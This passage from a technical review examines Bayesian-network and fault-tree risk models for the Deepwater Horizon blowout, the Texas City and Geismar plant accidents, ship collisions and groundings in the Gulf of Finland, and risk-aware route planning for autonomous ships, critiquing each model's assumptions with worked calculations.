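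The crew tested the seal and misread the result. They then followed BP's plan and removed the upper part of the heavy drilling mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas, before setting a second cement plug near the surface. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) explains that this left the blowout preventer as the only physical barrier. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* concluded that oil and gas entered the well undetected.

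Both of the preventer's control pods had wiring faults. The fault in the blue pod had drained a battery and disabled the pod. In the yellow pod, a valve's two coils were miswired so that they would have worked against each other, but another flat battery had disabled one coil, so the other could open the valve. The blind shear ram, which should cut the drill pipe and seal the well, therefore began to close. But the pipe had buckled and lay off-centre, so the ram closed only partway.

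In the yellow pod, a second fault cancelled the first. A fault tree made of AND and OR gates cannot represent this, but a conditional probability table can if someone thinks of the combination beforehand.

### A network for deepwater drilling

Khakzad Rostami modelled deepwater blowouts in another chapter of the 2012 thesis, using probabilities from a 1978 study of Canadian Arctic waters and a 2002 reliability handbook. The probability of a kick is 0.0122. A kick becomes a blowout if the crew fails to detect it (0.0000086), if the casing cannot hold the pressure (0.0002), or if all four parts of the blowout preventer fail. Each part fails one time in 10,000, and the model treats them as independent, so the last probability is only 10⁻¹⁶. The bow-tie therefore gives a blowout probability of about

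0.0122 × (0.0002 + 0.0000086) = 2.55 × 10⁻⁶

The Bayesian network adds two shared causes. The crew may use the same density meter to mix the mud and to check returning mud for signs of a kick. Poor cementing may both weaken the casing and let mud escape into the rock, which lowers the pressure in the well. For illustration, Khakzad Rostami assumed that poor cementing raises the probability of losing mud from 0.01 to 0.1. The probability of a blowout then rises to 4.60 × 10⁻⁶.

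Almost all of this 80% increase comes from the cementing. The thesis's inputs imply that poor cementing raises the probability of a kick from 0.0122 to about 0.0225. In the network the casing fails only when the cementing is poor, so the calculation becomes

0.0002 × 0.0225 + 0.0000086 × 0.0122 = 4.6 × 10⁻⁶

If poor cementing raised the probability of losing mud to 0.5 instead of 0.1, the result would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The difference between the bow-tie and the network therefore depends on a probability chosen for illustration.

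Khakzad Rostami also entered an invented five-week record of precursors, including failures of the pump and its power supply. The probability of a kick rose more than fourfold and that of a blowout more than sevenfold. The sevenfold rise is hard to reconcile with the inputs, because these precursors make kicks more likely but do not weaken the barriers that follow. By the arithmetic above, a fourfold increase in kicks would make a blowout only about two and a half times as likely.

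The most probable sequence leading to a blowout, with a probability of 0.35, differs from Macondo at almost every step.

| | Most probable blowout in the network | Macondo |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Drilling a development well | Temporarily abandoning a well |
| Why the pressure fell | Mud escaped into the rock | The crew replaced mud with seawater |
| Detection | The crew noticed the kick | The crew did not notice it in time |
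| Blowout preventer | Worked | Did not seal the well |
| Casing | Failed to hold the pressure | Oil and gas entered it from below |

After a blowout, the network gives a probability of 0.975 that the casing has failed and 0.025 that the crew missed the kick. The failure probability of each part of the preventer stays at 0.0001, so an investigator who relied on the network would have had no reason to suspect the preventer. With a beta factor of 0.1, the probability that all four parts fail would be 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁶. Even then, the preventer would account for less than 3% of blowouts.

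Macondo is a fair test of only part of the network. Khakzad Rostami modelled drilling with a full column of mud, and stressed that other phases of a well's life have different barriers. A network for temporary abandonment, the operation under way at Macondo, would need nodes for the cement at the bottom of the well and for the pressure test. But a crew has to notice a kick in both operations, so the figure for failed detection is still worth examining.

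### How a crew can miss every warning

In the network, the crew can detect a kick from seven instruments, including a flow meter, a pressure gauge and a gas detector. For each instrument, the fault tree has one basic event for the instrument failing and another for an operator overlooking its reading. These events are all independent, except that the density meter has a shared role. Multiplying several small probabilities gives a 0.0000086 probability of missing a kick, or about one in 116,000.

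On a real rig, the same few people watch many of the instruments, and at Macondo they believed the well was sealed. Suppose a crew holds a similar false belief during one kick in a hundred, and in half of those cases explains away every warning. The probability of missing a kick then rises almost 600-fold, to about 0.005. The probability of a blowout rises fourteenfold, to 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. Missed kicks would then cause more than 90% of blowouts, so adding one node for this false belief would change which barrier matters most in the network.

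A later volume by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) contains plenty of material for such a node, including the crew's non-technical skills, a conversation between the well site leader and an onshore engineer, and the gap between how managers imagined the work and how the crew did it. Perez and Tan, in *Accident Precursor Probabilistic Method (APPM) for Modeling and Assessing Risk*, argue that drilling depends more on people than chemical processing does, because its instruments are less automated and conditions in the well change. Their blowout network includes human and organisational factors, but they applied it only to a small theoretical example.

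Another network models human error on the Deepwater Horizon. *Use of evidential reasoning for eliciting Bayesian subjective probabilities* starts from nine conditions that affect performance, such as available time, training and how well the crew works together. These can occur in 46,656 combinations, too many for experts to judge one by one, so the method groups the conditions under intermediate nodes. Experts may leave part of a probability unassigned. The analyst calculates the error probability twice, giving the unassigned part first to the best outcome and then to the worst. The difference between the two results shows how much the experts' uncertainty matters. However, anyone who grades the crew's training or teamwork today knows that the accident happened, which may bias their grades.

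The choice of model structure can change a blowout estimate far more than it did in Khakzad Rostami's comparison. *Blowout fire probability prediction of offshore drilling platform based on system dynamics* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a fault tree to estimate the probability of a blowout followed by fire at 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Entering the same basic probabilities into a simulation with feedback between people, equipment and organisation gives between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is at least 5,000 times the fault tree estimate.

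### The misread pressure test

In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure in the well and checks whether it rises again. A rise can mean that oil or gas is leaking in. On the Deepwater Horizon, the pressure rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, but the crew accepted the test as successful. A US court later found that this misreading was a substantial cause of the disaster.

Tabibzadeh, von Winterfeldt and Meshkati (2018), in *A Signal Detection Model to Interpret Safety Tests in Offshore Oil Drilling*, calculated how much pressure a crew should accept. Their model has the form of a small Bayesian network with a decision attached. A leak in the well and a leak in the preventer's upper seal are the two parents of the pressure reading, and the crew accepts or rejects the test after seeing the reading. If we leave aside the preventer's seal, the crew should reject the test when

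P(leak | reading) / P(no leak | reading) > cost of wrongly rejecting / cost of wrongly accepting

In the basic case, wrongly accepting a leaking well costs 2,000 times as much as wrongly rejecting a sound one, so the crew should reject the test even if the probability of a leak is only about 1 in 2,000. Tabibzadeh and colleagues then looked for assumptions that would justify accepting a reading of 1,400 psi.

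| Prior probability of a well leak | Cost of wrongly accepting, relative to wrongly rejecting | Highest acceptable pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 247 psi |
| 0.00001 | 300 | 837 psi |
| 0.00001 | 250 | No limit |

To accept the reading, the crew would have had to think a leak was 2,000 times less likely than in the basic case and also greatly underestimate the losses from a blowout. The jump from 837 psi to no limit is odd, because a higher pressure should be stronger evidence of a leak. It probably comes from the shape of the distributions assumed for very high readings.

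The crew had the most important evidence in this reconstruction, the pressure reading, before the blowout, but the rest came later. Tabibzadeh and colleagues consulted drilling experts about the model, and four of those experts helped supply its numbers. The researchers chose this test because investigators had identified it as decisive. Even so, the conclusion that 1,400 psi should have stopped the work holds under a wide range of assumptions. A crew could use such a limit on another well without accepting any estimate of the blowout rate.

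### Eleven years of incidents at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a distillation tower after a shutdown. They overfilled it because of a faulty level reading, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

Kalantarnia (2009), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment Using Accident Precursor Data and Bayesian Theory*, asked whether earlier incidents could have given warning. The study updates an event tree using the method described earlier, without a Bayesian network. The tree starts with too much liquid entering the tower and has 190 possible outcomes. Its structure came from the investigators' 2007 report, and its prior probabilities came from plant data and safety experts.

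The same report supplied the incident record. From 1994 to 2004 the unit had eight releases or fires, three of them in February 1994. In 1995 somebody left a valve open for more than 20 hours, and hydrocarbon vapours were "pouring out" of the vent system, according to the unit's logbook. All eight events happened before the explosion, but the investigators compiled the list that Kalantarnia used.

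Judging by Kalantarnia's risk figures, the updated probability of a release rose from about 0.0013 in the first year to 0.0097 in the eleventh. A straight line fitted to the results forecast 0.0091 for the twelfth year, slightly below the eleventh-year figure. Kalantarnia concluded that the accident "was predictable" and that the method might have helped to prevent it.

But the forecast is far too low. The model gave a less than 1% chance of at least one more event in the following year. Simply counting the incidents gives a chance of about 52%, since eight events in 11 years is an average of 0.73 a year.

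One reason is that some of the priors are very strong. Each of the tower's relief valves has a Beta(80, 5253) prior, equivalent to more than 5,000 earlier demands. Eight further failures would raise a valve's mean failure probability only from 0.0150 to 0.0165. The event tree also treats the barriers as independent, and Kalantarnia acknowledges that the study does not address dependence in the data.

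A forecast of "a release" is also much less specific than a forecast of what happened. None of the numbers was specific to an overfilled tower during a restart or to the deaths of 15 people.

### The standby reboiler at Geismar

The Williams plant at Geismar had two reboilers, which used hot water to heat propane. In 2001 engineers added valves so that one could run while workers cleaned the other. Closing these valves also cut the idle reboiler off from its pressure relief. By June 13, 2013, one reboiler had been idle for 16 months, and propane had leaked into it past the closed valves without anyone noticing. When a worker opened the hot-water valve, the propane boiled and the vessel burst. The accident killed two workers and injured 167 people.

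Butt (2019), in *Real Time Risk Monitoring in a Processing System using Bayesian Networks*, modelled the reboiler with 21 nodes. In the model, an accident can result from overheating, isolation from the relief valve, or a build-up of propane. Using inputs Butt calls "subjective values", the model gave an accident probability of 5.60%. Butt then modelled a redesigned system that gave each reboiler its own relief valve, as the investigators had recommended, and added automatic controls and a separate safety system. The accident probability fell by 96%, to about 0.2%. Since the inputs were subjective, the reduction mainly reflects how reliable Butt assumed the new equipment to be.

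Butt intended the network for real-time monitoring, with propane flow as its main input. The network calculates the risk from how often the flow is too high and whether an operator notices. But the reboiler that burst was idle, and propane had seeped in through closed valves, so monitoring for high flow would probably have given no warning.

The missing relief path, however, was visible in the plant's design for 12 years before the accident. An engineer could have found it by checking which valves isolated the reboiler, without knowing about the leak or estimating any probability.

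### Choosing the structure with the outcome known

Before an accident, an analyst has to choose which of many possible sequences to model. Afterwards, the investigation report shows which valve, test or belief mattered, and the analyst can give each a node. As with the Sunray network, a close match to the accident is weak evidence that the method could have predicted it, because the analyst would have built a different network for a different accident.

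A successful reconstruction also leaves out half of what a manager needs to know about a warning. Suppose that one site in 700 has a major accident each year, as in the European figures, and that a method would have raised an alarm at every one of them. If it also raises an alarm at 30% of the other sites, the probability of an accident after an alarm is

(1/700) / (1/700 + 699/700 × 0.3) = about 1 in 211

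If it raises an alarm at only 1% of the other sites, the probability is 1 in 8. Studying the exploded site alone cannot show which of the two cases is true. Texas City had 29 oil refining units and four chemical units, so somebody could run Kalantarnia's calculation on all 33 units' records up to 2004 and check whether the unit that exploded stood out.

Reconstructing more single accidents does not solve this problem. *Dynamic Risk Assessment of Process Operations* (Adedigba, 2017) adds the Tesoro Anacortes and Richmond refinery accidents, but it also starts from sites where something had gone wrong. Halim's network, which is based on many investigation reports, has the same problem.

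Reconstruction is more useful for finding what a risk analysis left out. The fairest way to do this is to start from documents written before the accident. Transocean, which operated the Deepwater Horizon, had carried out a hazard analysis of the rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this analysis covered component failures in the blowout preventer but not the limits of its design, although the rig used drill pipe that the preventer could not reliably cut. A network based on that analysis could have included a node for a broken ram, but probably not one for a working ram that met a pipe it could not cut.

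## Ship collisions and groundings in the Gulf of Finland

Ships rarely collide, but in busy waters they meet thousands of times a year, and their routes, speeds and sizes are easy to record. Analysts can therefore calculate how often ships would collide if neither steered clear, and then estimate how often both fail to do so. Much of this work concerns the Gulf of Finland, where ferries between Helsinki and Tallinn cross the main route to St. Petersburg and the Russian oil ports.

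### Counting encounters

The standard calculation multiplies two numbers:

expected collisions per year = collision candidates per year × causation probability

A collision candidate is an encounter in which two ships would hit each other if both kept their course and speed. The causation probability is the chance that nobody acts in time to prevent the collision. Multiplying the number of candidates by this probability gives the expected number of collisions. MacDuff in the Dover Strait and Fujii and colleagues in Japanese waters developed this approach in the 1970s. *Basic Modelling Principles for Prediction of Collision and Grounding Frequencies* (Friis-Hansen, 2007) describes the version used in IWRAP, a program that the international association of lighthouse authorities recommends for estimating collision probabilities.

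For two routes that cross at an angle θ, the number of candidates is

N = (Q₁ × Q₂ × D × V) / (V₁ × V₂ × sin θ)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of ships per unit of time on the two routes, V₁ and V₂ are the ships' speeds, and V is the speed of one ship relative to the other. D, the collision diameter, is the width of the strip within which the two hulls would touch.

In one of Friis-Hansen's test cases, two routes cross almost at right angles, and 10,000 ships a year use each. All the ships are 200 metres long and travel at 14.7 knots. D is then about 332 metres, and the formula gives 198 collision candidates a year. Multiplying by a causation probability of 0.00013, the suggested default for crossings, gives 0.026 collisions a year, or one every 39 years. Doubling the traffic on both routes would quadruple the expected number of collisions.

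For ships that meet head-on, the number of candidates also depends on how well they keep to their own side. In another test case, 10,000 ships a year sail in each direction along a 35-kilometre route. They keep an average of 300 metres from the centre line, with a standard deviation of 150 metres, which gives 70.5 candidates a year. An average distance of 200 metres would give about nine times as many.

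Analysts take these inputs from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. AIS records show how many ships of each type and size use a route and how they spread out across it. Analysts can learn much less from them about why a crew failed to act.

### Why nobody acts in time

Friis-Hansen discusses an older fault tree for ships that hit a fixed object. The crew fails to avoid the object if there is a human failure, or if the radar fails when visibility is low:

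causation probability = human failure + (1 − human failure) × radar failure × low visibility

A sleeping officer accounts for about 60% of the total in this tree. Friis-Hansen doubts this figure because crews should be especially alert in confined waters. Friis-Hansen also objects that the tree leaves out the navigational difficulties that lead to other human errors.

Friis-Hansen instead proposes a Bayesian network that models the officer of the watch, who is in charge of the bridge. Weather and daylight affect visibility, which limits how far away the officer can see another ship. That distance and the ships' speeds determine how much time is left before a collision. If visibility is one kilometre and the ships approach at a combined 30 knots, they have about 65 seconds. Whether the officer notices in time depends on how often the officer looks out of the window and at the radar, which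 depends on training, stress, other tasks and the layout of the bridge.

For a collision between two ships, the network contains two bridges that share the same weather and visibility. Fog can therefore make both officers miss the danger, just as one miscalibration can disable two sensors. Suppose each officer misses the other ship with a probability of 0.005 in clear weather and 0.1 in fog, and that there is fog 3% of the time. The probability that both miss is

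0.97 × 0.005² + 0.03 × 0.1² = 0.00032

Treating the two officers as independent would give a collision probability of only 0.00006. Traffic advice can be added as another node. If a traffic centre on shore prevented 80% of the collisions in fog, the probability would fall from 0.00032 to 0.00008.

Friis-Hansen's network gives a causation probability of 0.00009 for two large ships with conventional bridges and 0.00003 for two ships whose bridges are equipped for a single lookout. Friis-Hansen compares the first figure with 0.000084, a weighted average of values that Fujii and Mizuki derived from accident records, and concludes that the network is realistic.

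The agreement is closer than the data can justify. Fujii and Mizuki's values are uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction. The average also depends on the weights, which are 50% for head-on meetings and 25% each for overtaking and crossing. With equal weights it would be 0.000096. IWRAP's suggested defaults come mainly from Fujii and Mizuki's observations rather than from the network, so a user who keeps them gets no benefit from the network's detail.

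### Which factors matter most

In *Influences of variables on ship collision probability in a Bayesian belief network*, Hänninen and Kujala (2012) examined a more detailed network for the Gulf of Finland. They set each variable to each of its states in turn and recorded how the causation probability changed. They also used sensitivity analysis and mutual information, the measure Khakzad used to rank burning tanks.

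Whether a ship changes course during the encounter had the most influence, followed by the officer's action, assessment of the situation, detection of the danger, personal condition and incapacitation. Other distractions on the bridge, the view from the bridge, maintenance routines and the officer's fatigue had the least influence.

This ranking partly reflects the order of events in the network. A change of course prevents a collision directly, while fatigue can affect the outcome only through several later steps, each of which weakens its effect. Fatigue's low rank also contrasts with the fault tree in which a sleeping officer was the main cause, although the network's separate node for incapacitation may cover some of the same cases. Hänninen and Kujala found discrepancies between the influences in their model and those in the literature, and suggested improvements. They considered the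 ranking more valuable than the numerical values.

In *Estimating the Number of Tanker Collisions in the Gulf of Finland*, Hänninen, Kujala and colleagues (2012) combined a similar network with IWRAP's counts of collision candidates. They included the same sub-network for loss of control twice, once for each ship. To forecast collisions in 2015, they scaled up 2008 traffic under three assumptions about growth.

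| Growth in traffic | Expected tanker collisions in 2015 | Probability of none that year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.127 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.173 | 0.84 |
| Strong | 0.183 | 0.83 |

With average growth, a tanker collision would occur about every six years. Hänninen and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem high, because tanker collisions outside the ice season had been quite rare, but point out that the scenario has 60% more cargo than in 2007.

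The forecast also assumes that crews, equipment and rules stay the same. The growth scenarios change the number of ships and the mix of encounters, but not how well officers keep watch.

### From a collision to a capsized ferry

The harm from a collision depends on what happens after impact. In *A framework for risk assessment for maritime transportation systems*, Montewka, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) modelled a collision in the open Gulf in which another ship strikes a RoPax, a ferry that carries passengers and vehicles.

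Montewka and colleagues estimated the collision frequency in two ways. A traffic simulation gave 0.07 a year. The second estimate, from accident records, started with 0.2 collisions a year between ships of any type. They halved this because a ship in a collision may be the striking or the struck one, took a tenth because about one ship in ten was a RoPax, and excluded the three months of ice. The result was 0.0075, about a ninth of the simulated figure. The halving appears to be a mistake, since every collision between two ships has one struck ship. Without it the estimate is 0.015, which is still far below 0.07. They treated every value between 0.007 and 0.07 as equally likely.

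The network then follows the damage:

1. The collision speed, the angle, the point of impact and the masses of the ships determine whether the inner hull breaks. For ships of equal mass, simulations put the necessary speed at about 6.5 to 9 knots. The overall probability of a break is 0.61.
2. The probability that the damage is large enough for critical flooding is 0.15. This step assumes that the speed must be at least 20% above the one that breaks the hull.
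3. The flooded ferry may capsize if the ships separate and the waves are too high for its stability. The probability of capsizing from flooding is 0.018 per collision.
4. People die if the ferry capsizes before everyone has left. The model sets the share who die at one minus the time to capsize divided by the time needed to evacuate. If the ferry capsizes after 15 minutes and evacuation takes 30, half of those on board die.

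At the upper limit for the collision frequency, a ferry would capsize from flooding after a collision about once in 800 years, and at the lower limit about once in 8,000 years.

Stability is one of the two variables that most influence the result. Montewka and colleagues assumed four equally likely stability conditions, with critical wave heights from 2 to 5.5 metres. According to their wave statistics, waves exceed 2 metres about 27% of the time but 5 metres only 0.3% of the time. Better data on how ferries are loaded could therefore change the estimate considerably.

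The model's results reportedly agree well with historical records, especially for accidents with many deaths. But the records cover north-west European waters and include fires and groundings, and none of the recorded capsizings followed a collision with another ship. A model of collisions alone should give a lower risk than all accidents together, so this agreement is weak support and may mean that the model overestimates the risk. The probability of capsizing from flooding is a better comparison. Two earlier studies gave 0.0176 and 0.0189, close to the network's 0.018, while another study, of a ferry in the Atlantic, gave 0.042.

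Montewka and colleagues wanted to demonstrate a method and identify where better knowledge would help most. They do not claim to give "true numbers" for the Gulf.

### Oil spills and graded evidence

Goerlandt and Montewka (2015), in *A framework for risk analysis of maritime transportation systems*, used a similar chain for oil spills from tankers. More than five months of AIS data describe the encounters, including the area, ship types, and tankers' size and direction of travel. Other nodes give the speeds, angle and location of the impact. A damage model then determines which tanks break open and assumes that all the oil in a broken tank escapes.

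They also graded the evidence for each part on a scale from 1 to 5. The AIS data scored 4 for quality and 5 for amount. The data on how often encounters lead to collisions scored 5 for quality but only 1 for amount, because there had been few collisions. The spill model scored 1 for validation and 5 for bias, which means it probably overestimates the amount of oil lost.

Next they compared the grades with a sensitivity analysis, because weak evidence matters little if the result hardly depends on it. For example, they had poor data on the size of ships' fuel tanks, but tank size affects only small spills, so they made collecting better data a low priority. Whether a tanker collides and whether it is the struck ship had far more influence on the result, and the evidence for both was relatively poor. For variables like these, they recalculated the risk under alternative assumptions.

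| Size of spill | Probability per year |
|---|---|
| Below 10,000 tonnes | 0.004 to 0.01 |
| Up to 20,000 tonnes | About 0.001 |
| Above 20,000 tonnes | 0.0001 to 0.0003 |
| Above 30,000 tonnes | About 0.000003 |

The alternative assumptions could change the results by slightly more than a factor of ten, but small spills remained much more likely than large ones. The Gulf had equipment to deal with a spill of 30,000 tonnes. Goerlandt and Montewka write that the results could support the view that this capacity is enough, or even more than necessary. But the model covers only oil that escapes through the damaged hull. A fire, explosion or sinking after the collision could cause a larger spill, and Goerlandt and Montewka had little evidence about how likely that is.

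Accident records cannot confirm the estimates. No tanker had an accidental spill in the area between 1998 and 2014, but even if the probability of a spill were ten times the model's figure of 0.006 a year, there would be a 38% chance of no spills in 16 years.

The grades are also judgements, so two assessors may disagree about them. But they let a reader see that the traffic data are strong and the collision data weak, which a single probability of 0.006 would not show.

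### Groundings

Ships run aground for different reasons, and Friis-Hansen calculates them separately. Some ships follow their normal route but stray too far to one side. Others miss a turn and continue towards the shore. The chance that a crew does not check its position before reaching the ground is

exp(−d / a)

where *d* is the distance from the missed turn to the ground and *a* is the average distance between position checks. With a check every three minutes on average, a ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 1,390 metres between checks. If the ground is 3 kilometres beyond the turn, the probability is 0.115. Checking twice as often reduces it to 0.013. The analyst then multiplies by a causation probability, for which Friis-Hansen suggests a default of 0.00016.

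A ship can also drift aground after losing engine power. Friis-Hansen assumes that this happens 0.1 times a year for each passenger ship, which often has several engines, and 0.75 times a year for each ship of other types. Whether the ship runs aground then depends on the wind, the distance to the shore, and whether the crew can repair the engine, anchor or get help from a tug in time.

These formulas show where a ship is likely to run aground but explain little about why its crew missed the turn. *Towards an evidence-based probabilistic risk model for ship-grounding accidents* (Mazaheri, Montewka and Kujala, 2016) presents a Bayesian network built from accident and incident reports and grades the strength of the evidence behind it. Reports are a better source for causes than traffic data, and the incident reports add cases in which a ship narrowly avoided grounding.

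But like the offshore investigation reports that Halim used, they leave out ordinary operations, so they cannot show whether officers are tired more often before groundings than on safe voyages. *Bayesian network modeling of potential patterns in maritime safety performance* (Hänninen, 2015) raises this problem for accident models generally. After examining the collision network and the available accident data, Hänninen called the modelling of causes "questionable".

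Hänninen then studied inspections of foreign ships in Finnish ports, which cover safe ships as well as unsafe ones. Of the deficiency counts, the number of structural deficiencies was the most informative about whether a ship had been in an accident. However, inspectors had found few deficiencies of any kind, so the patterns were weak. The arrows in such a network need not represent causes, a flexibility that Hänninen counts among the method's benefits in *Bayesian networks for maritime traffic accident prevention*. If the arrows aren't causal, inspectors can use the network to help decide which ships to check, but not to predict whether repairing a deficiency would prevent an accident.

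### Using causation probabilities in other waters

The main criticism of these models is that analysts take causation probabilities from old accident records or expert judgement and use them in waters where they may not apply. The values for head-on meetings that Friis-Hansen lists differ by a factor of ten. Applied to the earlier example with 70.5 candidates a year, they give very different results:

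| Origin of the value | Causation probability | One head-on collision in about |
|---|---|---|
| Dover Strait | 0.0005 | 28 years |
| Study of spills in Danish waters | 0.0003 | 47 years |
| Drogden study, Denmark | 0.00013 | 109 years |
| Japanese waters | 0.000049 | 290 years |

Differences in how careful crews were may not fully explain why the causation probability was ten times higher near Dover than in Japan. MacDuff calculated it by comparing recorded accidents with the number expected if ships were spread at random across the channel, so any error in that assumption became part of the result. In the head-on example, moving the ships 100 metres closer to the centre line changed the number of candidates ninefold. Misjudging their position by that much would make the causation probability wrong by the same factor. Friis-Hansen therefore warns against combining the early values with more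 detailed traffic models.

Values also go out of date. Goerlandt and Montewka note that tanker companies have invested in safety programmes and that crews have better navigation support than they did when the recorded accidents happened. They think their model probably overestimates collisions for this reason.

Friis-Hansen addresses this by adjusting the causation probability to match local accident records. This corrects the total, but the records often contain too few accidents to do it well. If an area has had one collision in ten years, the 95% confidence interval for its yearly rate runs from 0.0025 to 0.56. Once analysts have adjusted a model to match local records, its agreement with them is also no longer evidence that the model is right.

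A Bayesian network allows a more specific correction, because an analyst can replace the parts that differ locally. In the fog example, raising the share of foggy weather from 3% to 10% increases the causation probability from 0.00032 to 0.00102. A cruder rule that Friis-Hansen cites doubles the probability where visibility is below one kilometre for 3% to 10% of the time, and multiplies it by eight where the share is between 10% and 30%. Under that rule, an area with 11% would get four times the probability of an otherwise identical area with 9%.

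The weather and traffic data in a borrowed network are easier to replace with local figures than its estimates of human error. Hänninen and colleagues used local data for weather and traffic, but based part of their network on earlier networks from the classification society Det Norske Veritas, which covered large passenger ships and electronic charts. Researchers would have to observe officers in the Gulf, at sea or in a simulator, to find out how often they miss a ship in fog.

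Friis-Hansen also recommends the method for comparing routes, which requires less accuracy. If the causation probability is wrong by the same factor on two routes, the safer one still ranks as safer. This works for evaluating whether to move a shipping lane away from a shoal, because the crews and weather stay the same. It is less reliable for comparing routes with and without a traffic centre, because their causation probabilities differ.

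## Autonomous ships that update their risk estimate while sailing

The networks for the Gulf of Finland produce figures for a report, such as the number of tanker collisions expected per year. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) want to run a Bayesian network on board an autonomous ship, where it would use sensor data as evidence and influence the ship's speed and route. A wrong probability would then change what the ship does, and there might be nobody on the bridge to question it.

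One argument for autonomous ships is that they could avoid human errors. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) cites European figures showing that 54.2% of the marine accidents and incidents investigated from 2015 to 2024 involved at least one human action. Removing the crew wouldn't necessarily prevent half of them. Crews also prevent accidents, which the records leave out, and limit the damage when one happens.

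### From unsafe commands to a network

Mazaheri and colleagues could build their grounding network from accident reports, but autonomous ships have had very few accidents to learn from. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method proposed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst looks for commands that could be unsafe as well as parts that could break. This suits software, which can give a dangerous command while every component works as designed.

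The procedure has six main steps:

1. Describe the ship as a hierarchy of controllers. In the case study, a remote operator on shore plans the voyage, a guidance system adapts the route, and lower-level systems handle steering and power.
2. Define the hazard. Here, it is that the ship does not keep a safe distance from obstacles.
3. Ask how each command could lead to the hazard. A command can be missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. For example, the guidance system could choose a route that passes too close to an obstacle, or choose a safe route too late.
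4. Find scenarios in which this could happen, and their causes. Utne and colleagues list seven for the first of these unsafe commands. In one, the guidance system mistakes an iceberg for a cargo ship and expects it to give way.
5. Turn the results into a network. The hazard is the final node, with the unsafe command as its parent. Behind the command are nodes for the seven scenarios, and behind those are 17 risk-influencing factors, such as visibility, traffic density and speed.
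6. Give each node its states and probabilities, and connect the measurable ones to sensors and other data sources.

The hazard analysis also helps determine where the arrows go. Bad weather makes it harder to estimate the ship's own position, track other vessels, find a safe route and follow it, so the weather node has arrows to four scenarios. Mistaking an iceberg for a ship matters only because it leads to a wrong prediction of how the object will move, so that node has an arrow to the prediction, not directly to the unsafe command.

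During the voyage, new readings change the states of the input nodes, and the network recalculates the probability of the hazard. The conditional probability tables normally stay the same, whereas the updating with near misses described earlier revises the failure probabilities themselves. If fog raises the calculated risk, it does so because somebody on shore has already decided how much fog matters, and the recalculation doesn't test whether that judgement was right.

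Utne and colleagues left the probabilities to later work and did not validate the network. Filling in the probability tables would be a large task. For example, the node for predicting another vessel's intentions depends on six listed causes and two other scenarios, so with the proposed states its table would have 8,748 rows.

### Weighing risk against cost

A control system can use such a network to respond to the current risk, or to simulate several possible actions and compare their risks. Some ships already have a simpler tool of this kind. Dynamic positioning systems, which use thrusters to hold a ship in place, can calculate whether the ship would stay in position after any single failure in its thrusters or power supply, but not how likely that failure is.

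Johansen and Utne (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, connect a Bayesian network to a "supervisory risk controller" that chooses which machinery to run, which control mode to use and what speed to target. The controller considers operating costs as well as risk, since minimizing risk alone would often mean keeping the ship in port.

Suppose that running a second engine costs 50 euros an hour and reduces the probability of losing propulsion from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 an hour. Close to rocks, where a loss of propulsion would cause a million euros of damage, the second engine prevents an average of 90 euros of damage an hour, which is more than it costs to run. In open water, where only one loss in a hundred would cause that damage, it prevents an average of only 0.90 euros an hour. The best choice of machinery can therefore change several times during a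 voyage.

Gezer and colleagues publish the weights for a similar decision about routes. Their network gives the probabilities that a collision or a grounding will have negligible, marginal, moderate, critical or catastrophic consequences, which have weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256 respectively. Multiplying each probability by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 256 gives a risk index between 0 and 1 for each hazard.

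Suppose that on the direct route into a harbour, the probabilities for a collision are 0.16 for moderate consequences, 0.12 for critical and 0.02 for catastrophic. The collision index is then

0.16 × 16/256 + 0.12 × 64/256 + 0.02 × 256/256 = 0.06

If the grounding index is 0.04, the combined index is

1 − (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.04) = 0.098

With the published settings, and apart from a small charge for turning, the cost of a route is

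0.1 × length + 90 × length × average risk index

where the length is in metres. A longer route with half the risk compares as follows:

| Route | Length | Average risk index | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 600 metres | 0.098 | About 5,300 |
| Detour | 900 metres | 0.05 | About 4,100 |

The ship takes the detour. The planning program also rejects any stretch where the index exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point, even if the average is low.

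Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate the network to accident data, and they use its probabilities only to compare places and routes. Taken literally, the limit would allow a ship to pass a point where the probability of a catastrophe is 14%, if nothing else added to the index.

Suppose a designer raises the weight of catastrophes from 256 to 1,024 to take them more seriously. Because the program divides every weight by the largest one, the collision index in the example falls from 0.06 to 0.03. The ship can then accept more risk of critical damage than before, unless the designer also lowers the limit of 0.15.

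### Tests in simulations and on the water

Most of the published tests are simulations. Kaya, Gezer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*, tested an earlier version of the planning program among fixed and moving obstacles. The program tries random points, links them into possible routes and keeps the route with the best combined score for distance and risk. Kaya and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of five settings, which differed in how heavily the program weighted distance relative to risk.

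| Weight on distance | Average extra length, compared with the last row | Average hazard probability | Highest hazard probability in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2% | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | – | 0.15 | 0.51 |

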